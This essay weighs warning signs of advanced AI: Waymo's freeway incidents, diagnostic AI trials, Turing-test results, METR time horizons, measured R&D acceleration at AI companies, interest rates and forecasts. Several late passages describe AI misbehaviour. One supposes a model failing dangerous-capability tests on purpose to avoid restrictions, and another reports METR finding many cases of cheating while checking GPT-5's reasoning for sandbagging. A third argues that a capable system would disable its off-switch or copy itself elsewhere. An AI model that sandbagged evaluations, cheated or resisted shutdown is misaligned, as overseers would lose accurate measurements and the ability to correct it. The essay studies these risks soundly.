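Waymo has had repeated problems on freeways. It started driving on them in California in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 because of safety concerns at roadworks, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It resumed in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 15 areas, and has now stopped them in all five (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California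 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's robotaxis off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after incidents in construction zones. The department pointed out that the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken steps to fix the problem (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Eleven of them had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October.

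Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are now looking into nearly 3,000 vehicles, and that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they barely affect its safety statistics. The regulator was still right to worry about them, because a car that drives safely past a road crew ten times and hits it on the eleventh could kill several people, and nobody would have predicted that from the injury rate.

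### Has the self-driving milestone arrived?

The answer depends on what "self-driving" was supposed to mean.

| Definition | Reached by late November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in some cities | Yes. San Francisco has had them since 2022 |
| Fewer injuries than human drivers on mapped city streets | Very probably, for Waymo |
| Driving wherever and whenever a competent person could | No |
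| A tenth of all American driving | No. Waymo does about one mile in 10,000 |

FutureSearch estimates that Waymo drives about six million driverless miles a week, or 312 million a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach a tenth of the total. Its rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026. If that pace somehow continued, a thousandfold increase would take another five and a half years.

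Someone who had promised to invest in defences once the first definition was met would have started in 2022, but under the last definition they would probably still be waiting in the 2030s. Etzioni's phrase, "human-level driving", could mean either the second definition or the third. His wheelchair example suggests that he cared about unusual situations, in which case the milestone has not been reached, but a reader who looks only at the injury data could reasonably conclude that it has.

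### AI doctors

The most relevant trial for Etzioni's third canary tested whether an AI could interview patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE, a language model built for medical conversations, with 20 primary care doctors. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and discussed their symptoms by text, without knowing whether they were writing to a doctor or to AMIE. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists who read the conversations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26 measures of things such as politeness and how well it explained the condition.

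The format favoured the machine because doctors rarely diagnose strangers through text chat. They couldn't examine anyone, or notice that a patient looked grey and was struggling to breathe.

Microsoft researchers tested harder diagnoses in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles. The AI or doctor started with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before naming the disease. Microsoft's system solved about 80% of the cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors were generalists who couldn't look anything up or consult a colleague, and ordinary patients seldom have such rare diseases.

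Evidence from real clinics is less dramatic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI model that checked their notes and warned them about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The model was useful, but clinicians still saw the patients and made every decision.

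The difficulty may lie in getting the right information from the patient. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details, and the models didn't always prompt users for them.

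AMIE's training for interviews might have prevented some of those failures. But Etzioni wanted an AI that could approximate a human doctor across many tasks and unexpected situations. AI can now do parts of a doctor's job extremely well, but no trial has yet tested an AI on the whole job.

### The language tests fell first

Etzioni's trophy question was based on a *Winograd schema*, a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, where the reader needs common sense to tell which. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best score by a language model on a set of these problems from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

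In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) had already reached 90% on the original problems months before Etzioni's article came out. Several of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which he ran. They doubted that their model had much common sense, since it might have been exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. So they wrote a larger and harder set, on which the best models at first scored no more than 79%, compared with 94% for people. Kocijan and colleagues later wrote a history of the challenge, titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

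Alexa couldn't hold a substantive conversation in 2020, but OpenAI's ChatGPT could on many topics by the end of 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT and 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part. Those scores would have been enough to pass the first stage of Etzioni's version of the Turing test.

Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran a version closer to the original, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Of the 284 participants, those who acted as judges exchanged text messages with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell would choose the computer half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time, so it seemed more human to them than the real people did. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the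 time.

GPT-4.5 did this well only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew a lot about internet culture. Without that instruction, judges chose it as the human only 36% of the time. This partly supports Etchemendy, who thought that the test rewards a talent for fooling people. An expert who questioned the model for an afternoon might have identified it as a machine.

Etzioni had said that passing the Turing test would mean human-level AI was already here. Almost nobody drew that conclusion when GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute chat version, and he had wanted a much more careful examination. But he considered the Turing test too late to be a warning, and AI passed its common form before the self-driving cars arrived. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a milestone by how advanced it sounds.

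### Does AI formulate its own learning problems?

*Response to Oren Etzioni* disagreed with most of Etzioni's article but said that this milestone probably wouldn't be reached within ten years. AI systems reached parts of it much sooner. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes a system that proposed hypotheses about machine learning, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote up the results. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading AI conference, and one scored well enough with the reviewers for acceptance.

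A workshop has a much lower standard than the main conference, and people chose the general subject and which papers to submit. Companies have since given AI a much larger share of their research, although people still set most of the goals. Etzioni never specified how much of the process the machine had to do. This canary has fallen if labelling data and designing an experiment are enough, but it mostly hasn't if the AI has to decide for itself what is worth learning. As a result, there is no date on which everybody would have noticed it fall.

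### Why did driving take longer than conversation?

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in 2025, while the best driverless cars still can't drive reliably near traffic cones. Etzioni didn't predict the order in which AI would reach his canary milestones, but people who wait for self-driving cars before investing in defences assume that driving comes fairly early. That assumption seemed natural in 2020, because most adults can drive and very few can win an olympiad medal.

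The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this pattern in the 1980s. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning feels difficult because it is recent. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

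Driving also demands great reliability in rare situations. American drivers have one police-reported crash about every 476,000 miles. Suppose a driverless car meets a strange situation every 1,000 miles, crashes whenever it misjudges one, and otherwise never crashes. To match human drivers, it has to judge at least 475 of every 476 strange situations correctly. A chatbot that answered 95% of questions correctly would be far below this standard but still very useful, because people can throw away a bad answer and ask again.

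Situations that are strange to a self-driving car can look ordinary to a person. In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of a bendy bus because its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary one. The software rejected laser measurements that had detected the bus correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to the federal road safety agency, uses the crash to argue that companies must keep updating their models, since a fleet that moves to another city may meet different buses. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes a related problem at roadworks, where the detailed maps the cars rely on can be out of date once the cones are moved.

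However well a self-driving car drives, it still needs permission to operate. Waymo still can't take passengers to or from Los Angeles International Airport. An airport representative said in 2025 that the airport would move to include Waymo once the airport's automated train was finished, but after years of delays the train won't open before February 2027. Officials in San Diego want more power over where self-driving cars can go.

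Etchemendy worried in 2020 that a jury might punish a company for one accident that an attentive human would have avoided, even if its cars were much safer overall. Etzioni shared this worry and thought that if the technology could reduce the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, there was a moral imperative to use it.

Cost can also delay deployment, because a company with an excellent self-driving system can still need years to buy vehicles, build depots and find enough customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been using the cars to prepare for new areas.

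These delays make widespread self-driving a poor canary for a funder who is waiting to invest, because its absence is weak evidence that advanced AI is far away. Someone who watched only for driverless cars would have felt reassured from 2020 to 2026, while AI learned to hold conversations, pass university entrance exams and solve olympiad problems. None of those achievements amounts to advanced AI, which may still be far away, but safety rules, construction delays and empty taxis would have kept driverless cars off most roads either way.

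### How well did researchers predict milestones?

Etzioni gave no dates, but AI researchers have given plenty. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would be able to do a range of tasks, and published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The median forecasts included:

- folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant: about 2022
- translating languages: 2024
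- writing a high-school essay: 2026
- driving a truck: 2027
- equalling the best students in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition: about 2050
- working as a surgeon: 2053.

AI learned to write essays earlier than researchers had forecast, since ChatGPT could write a decent one in 2022. Driverless trucks may be roughly on time. Land Line reports that the company Aurora plans to have 200 more in operation by the end of 2026. Laundry was late, because no robot could do it as well as a shop assistant in 2022. The forecast for mathematics looks far too slow, although the olympiad that AI mastered in 2025 is for school pupils and isn't the same test as the one in the forecast. Researchers had expected AI to master laundry almost 30 years before mathematics.

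The researchers' dates look better when scored together. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the milestones had happened, while the researchers' forecasts implied nine. He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come correspondingly sooner, so they weren't systematically too slow or too fast. But 0.21 isn't much better than always saying 50%, and someone waiting for a particular milestone needs the forecast for that milestone to be accurate.

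The researchers were much less consistent about advanced AI itself. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median forecast was a 50% chance within about 44 years. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the median forecast was a 50% chance within about 121 years.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Both questions were only about feasibility, and respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Perhaps the word "occupation" made respondents imagine a robot nurse or judge and think of reasons society wouldn't want one. If so, they confused capability with deployment, as people do when they use the number of driverless taxis to measure how capable AI has become.

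*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, still found the gap. The question about tasks gave 2047 and the question about occupations gave 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey only a year before. A funder asking whether advanced AI is too distant to worry about can therefore get an answer of 24 years or 93 years from the same survey, depending on which question she reads.

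## Which indicators can be watched now?

A milestone such as the driverless car informs a funder only once, possibly years too late. An indicator gives her a new number every few months, so she can see how far AI has come and whether progress is speeding up. People who follow AI progress mostly watch the length of tasks a model can complete, how much AI speeds up AI research, economic data, and forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

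### How long a task can AI complete?

METR describes how it calculates a time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its success from the human time:

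probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives a success probability of one half when *t* equals *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents usually finish these several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its odds vary from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers start each task unfamiliar with the software, like new contractors, so someone who already knew it might need much less time.

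| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four rows in January, before correcting a statistical mistake in March. It estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about half that within weeks, and she concluded that her software forecasts had been much too cautious.

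In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It had only 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on five of them. If a model still succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond them to estimate the task length at which success would fall to 50%.

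Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those points reaches 50% at 24 hours. If the model succeeds on 75% of the eight-hour tasks instead, which could be a difference of one or two tasks, the curve reaches 50% at 113 hours. METR fits its curve to many more points, but the ranges in the table show the same problem.

METR followed up in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new set of tests. METR had added much longer tasks and some that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations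 useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A longer horizon would be a sign that AI can carry out larger projects without help, including harmful ones such as cyberattacks. But nobody knows what horizon would amount to advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which published the rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, once called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

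Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Time-horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task set in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, though neither model had changed.

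### From benchmarks to real work

OpenAI now publishes how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks figures from real tasks undermine METR's chart. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

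Optimists can find support in the same data. If we fit METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is crude because it uses only two points, and OpenAI's staff may have given the agents different tasks as they improved, which the company acknowledges in the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But it helps explain why people disagree about how fast AI is improving, because progress since March has been rapid for people who can throw away a bad result and try again, and very small for those who need reliable work.

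### How much does AI speed up AI research?

If AI speeds up AI research, every later danger will arrive sooner. Measuring this speed-up therefore indicates how much time is left to prepare defences, as well as what the models can do.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models lead under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents working alone succeeded at 35% of tasks of less than a day. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished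 models. These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim, which is about work under human direction, but the word "intern" suggests a more dependable colleague. OpenAI's researchers also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

OpenAI's researchers value the agents. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, though, and the agents' popularity doesn't necessarily mean they make the whole company faster.

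METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, where its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

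The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but even if they were right, Anthropic could be only about twice as fast overall. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speed-up is

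1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8.

Most of the remaining time goes on whatever AI hasn't sped up, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

METR's estimate could easily be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave a speedup of 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

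Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but spending could still have contributed because it also pays for researchers, data and experiments.

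OpenAI's measured speed-up is much smaller. On the company's internal version of the same index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the models differ, so this doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it's a good reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

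OpenAI wants a law requiring AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has also released figures for its models' *perplexity* over time and asked other companies to do the same, so that they share a measure for pacing development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

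Outsiders could compare companies if they all shared their models' perplexity scores on the same text and an independent body could check the results. Perplexity alone wouldn't be enough, because it's hard to tell from a better score whether a model could run a laboratory or attack a power grid.

### Growth and interest rates

Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while people with more dramatic expectations listen to the industry. Economic data have the advantage that AI companies don't produce them.

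In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether the economy is nearing a point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. He thought this depended mainly on how easily information technology could replace other inputs, such as labour. If the price of computing halves and businesses buy 2.5 times as much, they spend 25% more on it, and computing takes over a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 1.8 times as much, they spend 10% less, and growth depends increasingly on inputs that computers can't replace.

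Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was approaching, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that it was not near.

Positive results on all these tests would be hard to dismiss, but they might come too late to start a defence that takes a long time to build. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that economists need several years to recognise a new trend. A company might also automate its own research long before anything unusual appeared in the national accounts.

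Investors look ahead, so interest rates might give an earlier warning. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Borrowers would have to offer higher rates to both. In a simple version,

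real interest rate = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 1.5% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 2.5%. If investors expect 10% growth, it rises to 11%. Real rates have been nowhere near that, so the three economists inferred that markets didn't expect transformative AI soon.

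The inference is much weaker for a moderate risk. At a yield of 2.5% a year, a promise of $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $48 today. If buyers thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would be extinct by then, they would pay half as much, and the yield would rise to 4.9%. If they thought the chance was 5%, the yield would rise only to about 2.7%. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide such a small rise, yet a 5% risk can justify substantial spending, as the earlier cost-loss examples showed.

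Even investors who expect a catastrophe may have little reason to bet on it. They would profit only if other investors came to agree with them while there was still time to spend the money. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more so that they own shares when their wages disappear, and the extra saving would push interest rates down.

The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds was around 2.5% in 2025, about a percentage point higher than when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published their argument in January 2023. AI may not be the cause, since Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Share prices are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's very successful stock-market debut in November shows that investors expect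 large profits, but a company can earn those from a useful product that doesn't transform the world.

### Why do forecasts differ by decades?

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The experts' median answer was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. In July, the median dates on the forecasting website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

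The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI systems. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

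Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Metaculus's "weakly general" system has to pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old video game, while its general system must also assemble a model car. The extra requirements add four years to the forecast. A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't need to do any job except AI research. As thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*, people who talk about "timelines" may mean any of these, or the date when humans can no longer change course.

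But different definitions can't explain the gap between the panel's median date of 2050 and AI Futures' dates. The panel's experts were asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Futures' white-collar system has to outperform the top experts at virtually every task, which is at least as hard. If the two groups agreed about progress, AI Futures' date should be no earlier than the panel's. Instead, AI Futures gives roughly even odds that AI will meet its standard more than 20 years before the panel's median date.

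The groups must therefore disagree about AI itself, especially about whether it will accelerate its own development. Timing also explains a little of the disagreement, since the experts answered six months before METR published its report. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after he read it. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo now infer from the report how much AI was speeding up progress in November. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by then.

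AI Futures checked its new forecast by several methods. For example, extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extrapolating what staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. AI Futures published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain mistakes. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

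These methods aren't independent, because most use data from the same company. The METR report was also the biggest single reason AI Futures changed its forecast, so a funder who raises her estimate because of the report, and again because AI Futures raised its own, has counted the same evidence twice. She might learn more if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel moved its date ten years earlier, since those experts started out much more sceptical.

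### What outsiders can't see

Even the best-informed outsiders depend on what companies choose to share. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Someone reading only that version could reasonably have imagined a speed-up of 1.3 times. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 times and said it was plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded 2 times. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

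METR later concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic then had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster and make the danger worse. That risk is real, but a company with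 valuable secrets would also want people to believe in it. Showing the evidence in confidence to several independent reviewers would avoid much of the problem.

METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a more serious concern that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation and so may not be able to hold the company to account. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to its employees', but companies can still decide who gets access.

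The public also sees new models late. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration was 1.7 before METR had data from new unreleased models, and including them raised it to 1.9. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but otherwise kept its old pace.

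METR's time horizon data also has gaps, because METR doesn't test every model. In August, its website still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it hadn't measured. A flat line on its chart could therefore mean either that progress had stopped or that METR hadn't had time to test newer models.

Models can also distort the results. A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, for instance to avoid new restrictions. Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but fails half of those on purpose. Testers would record a score of 40% and might decide that the model was safe to release.

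METR looked for strategic underperformance in GPT-5 by having another AI read the model's written reasoning. It concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't doing this, though the check found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions also made METR more confident in its results (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Both checks need the company's help, and reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down what it is really doing.

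### Which indicator should change a decision?

| Indicator | Newest value | What it would warn of | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours (May 2026) | AI that completes long projects alone | Few long tasks; real work is messier |
| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks | 35% (October 2026) | AI that can replace researchers | The company reports it, and the mix of tasks can change |
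| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate (October 2026) | Less time to build defences | One company, with most of the evidence hidden |
| Nordhaus's tests | Mostly negative (2021) | AI transforming the economy | Probably too late |
| 30-year real interest rate | About 2.5% (2025) | Investors expecting explosive growth or extinction | A 5% risk barely moves it |
| Forecasts | Mostly 2027 to 2050 | An early arrival | Depends on whom you ask; often reuses the other indicators |

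The pace of progress matters most to someone who is deciding whether to wait, because it can change the right decision even if her estimate of the danger stays the same. Take the earlier example of a defence with a five-year build time, a programme that costs 20 units, and a signal that gives one to ten years' warning at the old pace. A funder who thinks a catastrophe has a 5% probability should wait, because waiting costs only

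0.05 × 0.4 × 500 = 10 units.

If AI progress becomes twice as fast, halving every lead time, waiting fails in nine cases out of ten and costs 22.5 units, so she should start now. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, waiting fails in six cases out of ten and costs 15 units, so she should still wait.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes both answers. Another rise in the time horizon wouldn't settle the question. A second company's figures might, if they also showed that the pace had doubled and outsiders could check them.

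## How much time would a signal leave?

Oren Etzioni, whose "canaries" for advanced AI included self-driving cars and AI doctors, thought people could safely wait until AI reached one of these milestones. He wrote that "we will have ample time" after that to design robust off-switches and identify red lines that AI shouldn't cross. He didn't say how many years he had in mind, or how long an off-switch takes to design.

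### Would the canaries fall too late?

*Response to Oren Etzioni* rejects the claim outright. It agrees that AI doctors would be a canary, but argues that a doctor has to combine so many different abilities that an AI able to do the job would already be close to human level. It makes much the same argument about AI that formulates its own learning problems and AI that can hold a substantive conversation. If this is right, anyone who waits for these canaries will start preparing when little time is left.

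He also claimed that Etzioni had said human-level AI would not be far away by then, which slightly overstates what Etzioni said. Etzioni called the canaries an early warning and left the full Turing test off his list because it would come too late. Etzioni evidently thought the four milestones lay somewhere in the middle.

A milestone that is both early and convincing is hard to find. Sceptics will want to see AI do something that requires most human abilities, and by the time it can, it will have few left to gain. An easier milestone would leave more time to prepare defences but convince fewer people.

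ChatGPT could hold a substantive conversation on many topics by the end of 2022, which was one of the canaries. Four years later, it still isn't clear that AI can do most intellectual work as well as people. This canary has given about four years' warning so far, which is some evidence for Etzioni's view. That is long enough to agree on some red lines, but much too short for research that takes 15 years.

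Developing an off-switch may be that kind of research. A system is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if nobody turns it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Nobody can say how long it would take to build a switch that such a system couldn't get around. *Response to Oren Etzioni* calls Etzioni's plan naive and refers him to other writing on why solutions of this kind won't work, starting with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

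### What Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi expected

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that we can count on any warning, because even inventors may think a technology is decades away until just before they build it. He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split, but he produced one in December 1942.

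Yudkowsky thinks that people who say an invention is "fifty years away" often mean only that they can't see how to build it. Not knowing how feels the same whether the invention is two years away or fifty.

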